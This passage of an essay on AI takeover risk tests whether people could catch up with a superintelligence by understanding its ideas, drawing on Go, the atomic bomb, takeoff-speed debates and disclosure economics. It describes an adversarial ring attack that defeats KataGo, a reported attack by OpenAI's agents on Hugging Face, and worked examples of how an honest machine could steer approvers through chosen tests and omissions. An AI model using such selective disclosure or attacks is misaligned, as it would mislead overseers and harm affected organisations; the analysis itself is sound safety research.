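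In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) studied a shorter period, comparing 749,190 moves from before and after February 2017, when players first got a public Go program, Leela, that was stronger than they were. They also found that moves improved, especially early in the game. An earlier draft, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), gives the size of the change for a slightly larger set of moves by 1,242 professionals. Before the release, the average human move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning chance relative to the program's move. The release reduced that loss by 0.756 points, or about 30 percent. Much of the gain came from avoiding severe mistakes, since the winning chance lost to the worst mistake in a game fell by 4 to 7 points.

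About 70 percent of the loss remained. For a very crude calculation, suppose a professional starts a game with a 50 percent chance of beating a program that makes no mistakes. If she loses 2.47 percentage points a move, her chance reaches zero in about 20 moves, and if she loses 1.71, it takes about 29. Losses in real games are less even, but the calculation shows how a person's play can improve a lot without changing the result.

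Neither study is an experiment, because no comparable group of professionals went without the programs, but the long flat period before 2016 makes other explanations unlikely. The timing also suggests that access to open programs helped players more than seeing AlphaGo's moves in its match. Only an open program let them analyze their own positions and see how it evaluated the alternatives. According to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), observing only an AI's actions may not improve human decisions much, but observing its reasoning seems to.

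### Which players learned most

Younger professionals gained more than older ones, and Choi and colleagues found larger gains for players in countries with more exposure to AI. Gains also varied with skill. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the standard patterns with which players open the fight for a corner in *The dual edges of AI*. Players had refined these patterns for centuries, but after 2017 they dropped many of them within a few years. The pattern that became most popular went from almost no use to 18.7 percent of all corner openings.

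The strongest tenth of professionals changed their patterns more than the weakest tenth did. The researchers' explanation is that a Go program gives a move and a winning chance but no reasons, so a player needs great skill to work out why the move is good and how to continue. This limits premise 1 even in a game with complete openness, because the weakest professionals, who are still experts, got less out of the same free program.

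Players also began to play more alike. The researchers' index of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. It makes sense for each player to adopt the new patterns, because they are better, but players who all learn from one source may also share its mistakes.

Some of the programs' skills may be hard to learn by study. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They used KataGo to predict who would own each point, added stones at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas changed together. Where these links are strong, a player can't settle one fight without affecting several others. Professionals now play positions with stronger links than their predecessors did. The trend began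 around 2008, well before AlphaGo, and was steepest just after AlphaGo's victory.

In balanced games, human errors rise steadily as the number of these fights increases, while the errors of the engines in the comparison seem to stay low. Professionals have learned from programs that complicated positions are worth playing for, but they still have to calculate in those positions with a human memory and limited time.

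### A match with a head start

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo in Seoul to mark ten years since AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Lee had played on even terms, but Shin received a two-stone handicap, so he had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Korea JoongAng Daily estimated that this head start was worth roughly 18 points of territory. KataGo had a 20-second limit, in which it could reportedly evaluate 26,000 variations.

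Shin lost the first game. In the second, KataGo opened with one of the long corner patterns that players have learned from programs, in which a single mistake can ruin a position. Shin knew the pattern and played through more than 50 moves without an error. A quarter of the board was then settled, leaving KataGo less room to create complications. Shin had promised to avoid fighting, but after checking that he had time to spare, he cut a large white group in two with his 102nd move. KataGo pursued him for nearly five hours, but Shin won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

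The third game, on Tuesday, was easier. The Korea Times reported that Shin's estimated chance of winning began at 99 percent and never fell below 95 percent. He concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

The opening of the second game illustrates premise 2. Programs had introduced patterns of this kind, people had studied them, and a program gained nothing by using one against a person who understood it. KataGo did gain points in the rest of the play. Shin started about 18 points ahead and finished the second game 4.5 ahead, so KataGo won back about 13 points in a game it lost. In the third game it won back about 7. These figures somewhat overstate the difference, since a player with a lead will gladly give up a few points for safety.

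The commentator Park Jung-sang, a professional of the highest rank, thought that even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult without the past ten years of learning from AI. If he is right, that decade of study was worth more than one stone. Yet the programs improved over the same years, and according to The Korea Times the gap between them and the best humans has kept widening. Some analysts had thought before the match that a human might need six stones. Shin said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with two, so he would have little hope in an even game.

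Three exhibition games can't show how large the gap is, but they fit the earlier model, in which a lead lasts even though people learn every idea.

### The ring that KataGo misjudged

A player much weaker than Shin has repeatedly beaten KataGo with an idea that came from a computer search. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo by having it practice against a fixed copy. Their program won most of its games against KataGo but played ordinary Go so badly that amateurs could beat it.

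The attacker's best trick is to let KataGo surround a small group, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop, and then slowly surround the loop from outside. KataGo treats the loop as safe long after a decent human player would see the danger. By the time its estimates change, it can no longer save the stones, and losing such a large group usually loses the game.

Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur on the research team, learned to carry out the trick without a computer's help. The Asia Business Daily's *Human Imagination* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. He said he placed his stones slowly and on a large scale to distract the program.

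In this case, understanding an idea did remove a superhuman player's advantage. Pelrine could use the idea about as well as the program that found it, as premise 2 requires. He didn't have to match KataGo's judgment elsewhere on the board or understand its better moves. The plan was simple enough to remember and took dozens of moves, so a person could carry it out at human speed. It also helped that KataGo did not learn between games. It kept making the same mistake, whereas a human opponent would have become suspicious of rings after two or three losses.

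KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these repairs stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring.

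This is the best evidence from games for the cancellation argument. It shows that a system can be far better than people at a task and still have a weakness that people can understand, exploit and teach to others, and that its makers may fail to remove. A superintelligence might have such weaknesses too. But people found this one by running an enormous number of practice games against a copy of KataGo that couldn't refuse to play or change its strategy. They would need similar access to a superintelligence, and they would have to use what they found before it noticed the losses and changed its strategy.

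### Contests without a fixed board

Shin had months to study KataGo before he faced it. A machine that wanted lasting power would have no reason to give its opponents a copy to practice on, or to show them its evaluation of a position. Both groups of researchers measured improvement among professional Go players who could consult a program freely, so their results are a poor guide to how much people would learn from an opponent that chose when to answer.

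The rules matter as much as the openness. A Go player knows what moves a program can make. Even a surprising move is one stone on one of 361 points, and she sees it immediately. She also knows her opponent's goal. A contest over money, technology or political power has no complete list of moves, so a person might not notice that her opponent has made one. The medieval observer in the earlier example couldn't have put an air conditioner on his list of possible cooling plans.

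Shin's victory suggests one reason for hope, which is that a large enough head start can make up for worse ideas. People would enter a contest with a superintelligence with an advantage something like a handicap in Go, because they own nearly all the factories, money and weapons. But programs can estimate the value of two extra stones from a vast number of games, and nobody has a comparable way to estimate the value of an army or an electrical grid against a machine that might get around it or take control of it.

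Games also let people lose and try again. Shin lost his first game on a Friday and had until Sunday to prepare for the next. Professionals improved over thousands of recorded games, and the most they could lose in any of them was a title or some prize money. The loser of a contest with a point of no return may not get another try.

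## What acting first is worth if others understand later

Premise 3 of the cancellation argument is that the explanation and the human response both come before the point of no return. A machine can make this false by acting before it explains, even if it eventually reveals everything.

### A timing condition

Let d be the delay between the machine's first use of an idea and the moment when people have followed it. Let r be the time people then need to build a response and put it in place, and let T be the time from first use to the point of no return. (T is now the time people have, not the time they need.) Late understanding removes the machine's advantage only if

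d + r < T

Suppose the point of no return comes 30 days after the machine uses its idea (T = 30), and people understand the idea after 10 days. If their response then takes 15 days, it is ready on day 25, with five days to spare. If it takes 40 days, they will have understood the idea for 20 days when the point of no return passes, but the response won't be ready until day 50. A clearer explanation would not be enough, because a 40-day response misses a 30-day deadline even if everyone understands the idea immediately. They would have to understand it more than ten days before the machine used it, which is roughly what an approval rule tries to arrange.

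The condition is only a bookkeeping device, and it leaves some things out. People can start some responses before they understand anything. For example, a bank that sees money disappearing can stop all transfers and look for the cause afterwards. But d also includes the time it takes to notice that anything has happened, which could be most of the delay if the machine is careful. A response can also fail even if it comes in time.

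T is often not a fixed date. Suppose a program starts with 1 percent of the world's computing power, doubles its share every week, and becomes unstoppable once it holds half, which takes about 40 days. A response that is ready on day 25 comes when the program has about 12 percent, and one that is ready on day 50 comes too late. If the program had started at half the size, people would have gained only one more week, but if it had doubled every two weeks, they would have had 79 days in all. In a contest like this, slowing the program's growth gains people more time than catching it when it is slightly smaller.

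The machine also has some control over all three quantities. It can delay its explanation, pick a plan that people need years to counter, or pick one that finishes in an afternoon. Estimating T from ordinary accidents and inventions would therefore be a mistake, since nobody chose those for their timing.

### The atomic bomb and the Smyth Report

The atomic bomb is a useful test because the United States explained it almost immediately after using it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945, and Nagasaki three days later. On August 11 the War Department released an official account of the project, which became known as the Smyth Report. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote it. The report described the secret laboratories and factories and explained nuclear fission and the chain reaction. Princeton University Press eventually sold almost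 127,000 copies.

Soviet scientists and engineers read the Smyth Report closely and consulted it when they ran into obstacles. A Russian edition of some 30,000 copies appeared on January 30, 1946. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy at the Los Alamos laboratory, had already given a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. A few people in Moscow therefore had the description before the bomb was used, so for them d was negative. Even so, the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb, roughly a copy of the American one, until August 29, 1949, four years and 23 days after Hiroshima.

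If d runs from Hiroshima to the Russian edition, it was just under six months, and r was the other three and a half years. The budget of the Manhattan Project, the American program, suggests why r was so long. Of the nearly 2 billion dollars it cost, more than 90 percent went on building factories and producing the material for the bombs, and less than 10 percent on developing and making the weapons. A country that understood every idea in the bomb still had nearly all of the expensive work ahead of it. The Soviet Union also had to do this work in a country that the war had wrecked.

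The Americans took a little under three years from the founding of the army's project in August 1942 to their first test in July 1945. The Soviet Union took longer, even with stolen designs and the official American explanation, the Smyth Report. Still, Bertrand Goldschmidt, who worked on the French bomb, thought the report was invaluable to any country starting out because it showed which approaches could succeed. Lewis Strauss of the US Atomic Energy Commission called its publication a serious breach of security. If they were right, the Soviet bomb would have taken even longer without it.

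General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had tried to publish only what would save a rival little time. Under one criterion for release, Smyth could include a fact if fifteen competent scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. Most of the nuclear physics stayed in. Groves wanted the metallurgy and much of the chemistry left out, on the grounds that the average scientist would lack the materials for such work. The published explanation therefore shortened d much more than it shortened r.

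One of Groves's cuts backfired. The first copies of the report included a sentence about fission products that absorb neutrons and can shut down the reactor that makes them. Groves had the sentence removed from the Princeton edition. The Russian translators noticed it was missing and concluded that the subject mattered.

So even with the explanation, the Soviet Union went four years without parity. But those years are also evidence that whoever acts first doesn't always win, since the United States was the only country with the bomb and did not take over the world. It had only a handful of bombs in 1946, was sending its soldiers home, and never seriously tried to use the monopoly to rule other countries. T was a matter of seconds for the people who died in Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union never reached a point of no return in losing its independence. The case shows how long a well-informed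 rival needed to catch up, but not whether four years would have been enough for a leading country determined to use them.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed the restraint the United States showed in the 1940s and doubted that a machine with a similar lead would act the same way. Governments often avoid a large gamble even when the odds favor them, partly because they already have a lot to lose. A plan to conquer the world also needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. A machine whose goal was to get as much of something as possible, and whose parts all worked toward that goal, would have fewer reasons to hold back. Nobody knows whether a real superintelligence would be like that, but the American example is still weak evidence about what a machine would do.

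The contest continued after the Soviet test. In response, the United States sped up its work on the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952.

### Bostrom's argument about lags

Bostrom used the history of such races in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. His answer depends on the time lag between the leading project and its closest follower, and on the length of the takeoff, the period in which a machine goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

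In past races for important technologies, such as nuclear weapons and rockets, the closest follower was usually a few months to a few years behind. If the lag is six months and the takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes before the follower has begun, and the follower may never get to start. If the takeoff lasts twenty years, both projects are improving for nearly all of that time, and the leader is never more than six months ahead. With a takeoff of about a year, either outcome is possible. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff (days or less) or a moderate one (months to years) was more likely than a slow one, so he expected a single winner unless the projects joined forces beforehand.

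The lag between leader and follower can shrink as employees change jobs, rivals copy products, and spies steal designs. A leader can counter this by keeping its discoveries secret, and it may also be able to use its improved machine to improve the next one. If a takeoff lasted two weeks, a follower that needed five months to learn everything the leader knew would be too late.

### The case that nobody gets far ahead

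The economist Robin Hanson accepted that machines would eventually outdo people at nearly all mental tasks. But when he read Bostrom's book in 2014, he could not believe that one small project could improve so much faster than everybody else. In his view, intelligence is the ability to do many different tasks, and it comes from thousands of separate parts that each have to be good. The leading project would have to improve most of these parts faster than the rest of the world put together. If better software makes it easier to write better software, that helps the project's competitors too. And if the project kept its improvements secret, it would lose the income from selling them, which it needs to grow.

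*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes Hanson's picture as a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people build on one another's inventions over decades. Hanson imagined somebody in the year 1000 who hears that something powerful called "industry" is coming. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry in his workshop and threatens the town with it. But industry took thousands of inventions and spread to thousands of places.

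Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson on the subject in 2008, agreed that knowledge spreads between countries, which explains why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead. But he worried that a machine might improve itself with discoveries that outsiders never learned. Hanson also thought software might need centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks far too slow. His argument about sharing doesn't depend on that forecast and could still be correct if everyone's machines improve quickly.

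Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave a shorter argument for a similar conclusion. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. He expected that version to have almost as much effect on economic growth and almost as much military value. By the time one project has the full version, its rivals would already have machines that are nearly as good. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a reader's attempt to reconstruct his reasoning, suggests that the rivals could then fight back with some success.

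Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The whole process might last only a few years, with everything changing quickly throughout, so a legislature that needs three years to pass a law could struggle to keep up.

The atomic bomb partly supports Hanson and Christiano. The ideas spread through publication and theft, and the monopoly ended, but the factories needed to build the bomb spread much more slowly. By contrast, a competitor who obtains a program can copy it in minutes, so the gap between understanding an AI system and having one could be much shorter than three and a half years, at least for a competitor that already owns enough chips to run it. But if the AI's advantage later depends on weapons, laboratories or power plants, competitors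 would again take longer to catch up.

### A decisive lead without a sudden leap

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to show that one project could gain the ability to take over the world even if progress was gradual. He started from Christiano's description of a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo argued that during the industrial era, a military force was often almost helpless against one with 30 more years of progress. New types of warship repeatedly made whole fleets obsolete, and a pilot fighting planes 30 years older would be limited mainly by ammunition. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. But if progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between 3 years and about 4 months might be worth as much as 30 years was then, and technology companies often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30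 percent chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage in such a world, without any sudden jump in ability.

He later withdrew a central part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress then becomes ten times faster for everyone, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to hold 3,000 secret ideas.

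Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the time between them shrinks a lot, even though the distance still grows slightly. The wind stands for public discoveries, which any project can use.

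The example also shows that faster progress alone need not bring domination closer. If domination takes a lead of 3,000 ideas, that is 30 years at the old pace and 3 years at the new one. The leader, who is 300 ideas ahead, has a tenth of what it needs at either pace. One of Kokotajlo's readers suggested that the lead in ideas might be what really matters, and Kokotajlo thought this might be right.

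Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He thought it would probably be enough for a single company to do 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress sped up. He doubted only that a smaller body such as a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that the company could gain control of the government without defeating it in a war, through lobbying and activism backed by better technology than other lobbyists had. He added that AI systems might already control the company.

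Kokotajlo came to think that points of no return matter more than decisive advantages, and the two can come at different times. A group that controls the courts, the police and the main sources of news may be impossible to remove long before it could win an open war. Someone who watches only for military superiority would then overestimate how much time is left.

The correction to his argument also does little to help the people who, in the cancellation argument, catch up by reading explanations. A leader's advantage in time shrinks only against rivals who speed up too. If human engineers need 18 months to understand an idea and build a response, they still need 18 months when ideas arrive ten times faster, so they fall ten times as many ideas behind. Another reader similarly argued that spying and leaks depend on people and might not speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo agreed that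 this would help a leader keep its ideas secret, but he wasn't sure it would help enough.

### Catching up with another machine

People could also use a rival AI to respond to the leading one. They would not have to understand the leader's ideas themselves if the rival reached the same ideas a few months later or learned enough to block them. Hanson and Christiano expect followers to keep up this way, and there is now some evidence on how far behind those followers are.

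Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of ability. It uses the index to compare closed models, which people can use only through their developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates, as of May 29, 2026, that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

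The gap between the leading closed developers was smaller still, as Christiano would expect. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, all released between February and April 2026, scored within about half a point of one another. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the newest open models could do many of the programming tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its success, including tasks that a model carries out in many steps on its own.

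The average probably understates how far open models lag. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months. When the questions are private, so that developers can't easily train on them, the lag looks more like eight to ten months. Some of that difference may come from bugs at the companies that run open models for the testers, which can lower the scores. The estimate also compares models that developers have released or announced, and a company's best internal model may be well ahead of anything it sells. For example, the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was internal.

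Whether a four-month lag is short or long depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasted five years, rivals four months behind would have machines nearly as strong as the leader's throughout. If the important part of it lasted three weeks, they would still be waiting for their next model when it ended. The four-month figure measures past performance, so it would be a poor guide if the leading project stopped publishing or began to improve much faster than before.

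Defenders who download a model also need chips to run it. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, in a commentary that Epoch AI summarizes, estimate that the world's capacity to run AI models grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. If they are right, defenders might have a suitable model but too few chips to run enough copies of it. This would make r longer in the condition, even though d had become very short.

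Even if another AI has enough chips, it protects people only if it serves them. In the late 19th century the European powers were close enough in strength to restrain one another, but this didn't protect Africans, whose land those powers divided among themselves. Two superintelligences of equal strength might likewise prevent each other from ruling alone and still leave people with no say. They might also reach an agreement. Kokotajlo's main worry in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* was that powerful AI systems would join together and replace the human order with one they preferred. More systems of equal strength would make such a coalition stronger.

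A loyal AI could help a great deal, however. It could watch for attacks at all hours, block some before any person understood them, and explain others. ChatGPT helped put the proof for Erdős problem 728 into readable form, and a trustworthy system four months behind the leader might do the same for a hostile machine's plans, which would shorten d. It might also help build the response. But people would often have to act on the system's advice before they could check it, so their safety would depend on its loyalty, which the cancellation argument had not seemed to require.

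### The attack on Hugging Face

An attack in 2026 shows what people can still achieve by understanding events afterwards. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source. Detailed reports followed on August 26.

The attack had therefore ended a week before anyone traced it to OpenAI's agents, and 44 days before outsiders could read a full account of it. These dates also show that d can differ a lot between groups of people. OpenAI knew the likely source on July 20 and could start to act on it. Other companies had to wait until late August for the details that would help them defend against a similar attack. If another group of agents had tried the same attack in early August, most of its targets would have known that it was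 possible but not how to stop it.

All of this knowledge came too late to prevent the attack, but it was still useful. Hugging Face could defend its systems without knowing who was responsible, but nobody could deal with the agents until someone knew whose they were. OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. The public and the authorities could also now question the right company. The reports helped with repairs too, because a company can properly close a weakness only after finding out what it was.

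All of these benefits depended on the harm being recoverable. Hugging Face still existed on July 20, and so did the courts, the power grid and the other companies that read the August reports. For most of the damage, T was very long, so a response could still help weeks later. Some losses in a computer attack are permanent from the start, since nobody can make an attacker forget data it has copied. If the agents had released a lethal virus instead, the same investigation on the same dates could have established who did it and how. It might have helped prevent another release, but it could not have saved anyone who died in the first week.

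The agents also made no lasting attempt to gain power, and OpenAI could investigate its own systems. A superintelligence that expected an investigation might attack the investigators first, or use the week before it was identified to copy itself elsewhere. This would increase d and r and reduce T.

People can lengthen T in advance, though, even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A hospital that keeps paper copies of its patient records can survive the loss of its network for weeks, and a country with spare transformers in a warehouse can rebuild part of its grid in months instead of years. But people have to pay for these precautions before they have a particular attack to point to, and understanding the attack later won't make up for not having them.

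## How a truthful explainer can steer people by choosing what to explain

Premise 4 of the cancellation argument is that the ideas the machine explains include the ones that matter for power. Even if everything the machine says is true, and people understand all of it and have plenty of time, the machine can still practice selective disclosure, which means choosing which true things to say. Lawyers, advertisers and job applicants do this every day, and their listeners know it. Economists have worked out in some detail when listeners can correct for the speaker's choice, and this depends mostly on what the listeners know about the speaker.

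### Choosing what to investigate

A speaker can steer people even while reporting everything he finds, if he chooses what to look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both think the defendant has a 30 percent chance of being guilty. The judge wants a just verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. The judge knows his motives and can see which investigation he chose.

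If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he orders an investigation that always reveals whether the defendant is guilty, she convicts 30 percent of the time. He does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of a thousand defendants, that is all 300 of the guilty and 300 of the 700 innocent. An incriminating result then means a 50 percent chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. So she convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

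The prosecutor can't do any better against a judge who reasons correctly. She may become more or less convinced of guilt, but her possible final beliefs, weighted by how often she reaches them, must average to the original 30 percent (here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). If she starts with a probability of guilt m and convicts at a higher threshold t, he can win at most m/t of his cases. The investigation doesn't make her decisions any more accurate. She is right in 700 cases out of a thousand (300 guilty defendants convicted and 400 innocent ones acquitted), the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

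The same numbers apply to plans that need approval. Suppose a machine proposes new industrial processes, people think each has a 30 percent chance of being safe, and they approve any process that seems at least 50 percent likely to be safe. Four in seven of the dangerous processes do visible damage within five years, and the other three do it later. The machine suggests a five-year trial and reports the results honestly. Every safe process passes, and so do three in seven of the dangerous ones. People therefore approve 60 percent of the processes, and half of those are dangerous. This happens even though the machine told them nothing false and they understood that the trial would miss later damage.

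Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that, under the design that serves the speaker best, listeners who choose the outcome he likes least are certain that they are right. In this example, every process that fails the trial really is dangerous. People could easily take that record as a sign that the machine is strict with its own ideas.

A threshold of 50 percent is far too low for anything that could do serious harm. If people approved only processes that seemed 99 percent likely to be safe, the machine could get approval for at most 0.3/0.99 of them, or about 30.3 percent, and only one approved process in a hundred would be dangerous. This is a large improvement, but after a hundred approvals there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one was dangerous.

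The example depends on what Kamenica and Gentzkow call the commitment assumption, which is that the speaker can't distort or conceal a result once he has it. American prosecutors work under a similar rule, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* requires them to disclose important evidence that favors the accused. Nobody can enforce a comparable rule on a superintelligence. But a weaker assumption leads to the same outcomes. The speaker can see the result privately and withhold some of it, as long as the listener knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he reports.

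Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a speaker who can commit himself in this way gains at least as much as he would from any other form of communication. So in this example the machine could not win approval more than 60 percent of the time, whether or not it can commit itself. But this limit holds only if people reason perfectly. If they forgot that a dangerous process can pass the trial, the machine could propose a one-week trial that every process passes and win approval every time.

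### When silence gives the secret away

The prosecutor and the judge start with the same information, but a superintelligence might know whether its plan was safe before anyone suggested testing it. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied speakers who already know the truth and can leave things out but cannot lie. Even then, the listener can sometimes learn everything the speaker knows.

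Suppose many sellers each have a certificate giving the true quality of their product, a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally common. A seller can show his certificate or stay silent, but he can't alter it. Buyers know that every seller has one. If they assumed that a silent seller's product was average and paid 0.5 for it, every seller with a better product would show his certificate. The silent sellers would then have products between 0 and 0.5, worth 0.25 on average. Once buyers realized this and paid only 0.25, sellers with products above 0.25 would show their certificates too. The price of a silent seller's product would fall to 0.125 and keep falling until only the seller with the worst possible product had no reason to show his certificate. Economists call this unraveling.

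If people were in the buyers' position, they could defend premise 4 even if they couldn't force the machine to disclose anything. The machine would reveal the flaws in its plans because people would assume something worse if it didn't.

But unraveling depends on buyers knowing that a certificate exists and what it measures. They also need to know that every seller wants a high price, so they can tell which kind of news a seller would hide. The seller, in turn, needs to be able to prove his claims at no cost.

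### Silence from a speaker who may not know

Company managers often withhold news that investors would like to have, such as their own earnings forecasts. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, tried to explain why they do this even when publishing the news wouldn't harm the business. He argued that investors can't be sure a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who has none. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller who knows nothing often can't prove it, which makes it easier for a seller who knows something to pretend otherwise.

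We can calculate how much the speaker hides. Let x be the value of something, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The speaker has evidence of x with probability p and wants the listener's estimate of x to be as high as possible. He shows the evidence when x is above some threshold t, hides it when x is below t, and is indifferent when x equals t.

The listener may meet silence for two reasons. With probability 1 − p the speaker has no evidence, and then x is 1/2 on average. With probability p × t he has evidence of a value below t and is hiding it, and then x is t/2 on average. A listener who hears nothing should therefore estimate x as

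[(1 − p)/2 + p t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p t]

A speaker whose evidence shows a value of exactly t gets an estimate of t if he reveals it, and the estimate above if he doesn't. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

p t² + 2(1 − p) t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The speaker hides everything below this value. The share of silences that conceal something also has a simple form, 1 − √(1 − p).

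| Chance that the speaker has evidence (p) | He hides values below (t) | Silences that conceal something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | does not apply |

When p is 1, this is the sellers' market again, and the speaker discloses everything. When p is lower, listeners still aren't fooled on average, because they discount silence by the right amount. At a p of 0.5, they value a silent speaker's product at 0.41 instead of 0.5. But they have to give every silent speaker the same value. A plan that the machine knows to be worth 0.02 is valued at 0.41, and so is a plan it has never examined, which means that an honest speaker with nothing to report is undervalued.

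People who deal with a superintelligence may be better off than Dye's investors on questions that they can name. A machine that has designed a dam has almost certainly worked out whether the dam would survive an earthquake, so if it says nothing about earthquakes, people should assume the worst. The more capable the machine is, the closer p is to 1 on such questions, and the less it can hide by keeping quiet. This supports premise 4, and it applies to most of the ordinary risks of a plan that people have already seen.

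People are worse off than Dye's investors when the machine leaves out an idea they have never thought of. An investor knows that the company has earnings and can notice when the manager doesn't mention them. The medieval householder in the earlier example would have noticed if his visitor refused to talk about cooling the house, but not if the visitor never mentioned radio. People can't treat an omission as a bad sign unless they notice it. Being suspicious of every omission wouldn't help much either, since the machine will be leaving out nearly everything at any given moment.

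People may also not know what the machine wants. Buyers know that a seller wants a high price, so they can take his silence as a sign of low quality. If a machine's goals are unclear, people can't tell which facts it would regard as bad news, so they don't know which way to revise their opinion when it is silent. For both reasons, premise 4 looks weakest for the ideas it is about, the ones that could give a machine power in a way people haven't imagined.

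### Correcting for a filter

A listener who can't learn anything from a speaker's silence might still discount what the speaker says. LessWrong's *Filtered evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, and adds that it can be useful if people consider it carefully. But it is hard to work out how careful to be.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagined a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may make only true statements, but he can leave out some of what he knows. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is known to be more common on boxes with diamonds. If the buyer became more confident with each fact like this and ignored that he had selected them, an arguer with enough facts to choose from could convince her of almost anything.

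In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that the buyer's confidence should rise steadily as the arguer talks and then drop suddenly when he stops, because she then learns that he has no more points. Suppose he would have eight good points if the diamond were in the box and four if it weren't. A fifth point would then prove that the diamond is there, and stopping after the fourth would prove that it isn't. But a buyer with time for only three points learns nothing, since the arguer could make three in either case. She can probably guess how many good points a human salesman could make about an empty box, but she would have little idea how many a superintelligence could make.

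Correcting for the machine's choice of which results to report can make a large difference, even in a simple case. Suppose people think a plan has a 30 percent chance of being safe. A safe plan passes any given test 90 percent of the time, a dangerous one passes half the time, and each test is independent of the others. The machine truthfully reports that the plan has passed five tests. If it ran only those five, the chance that the plan is safe rises to 89 percent. If it ran twenty and picked five passes to report, the chance stays at about 30 percent, because a dangerous plan would almost always pass at least five tests out of twenty. People who fully understand the five tests still can't tell whether the chance is 89 or 30 percent unless they also know how many tests the machine ran.

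Another commenter, Will_Newsome, made a similar point with a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which has money behind it, and the host then opens door 2 to show an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room that the contestant didn't pick, she should switch doors. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when she has already picked the money, she should stay. The empty room looks the same in all three cases, but her best choice depends on which rule the host is following, and she doesn't know that.

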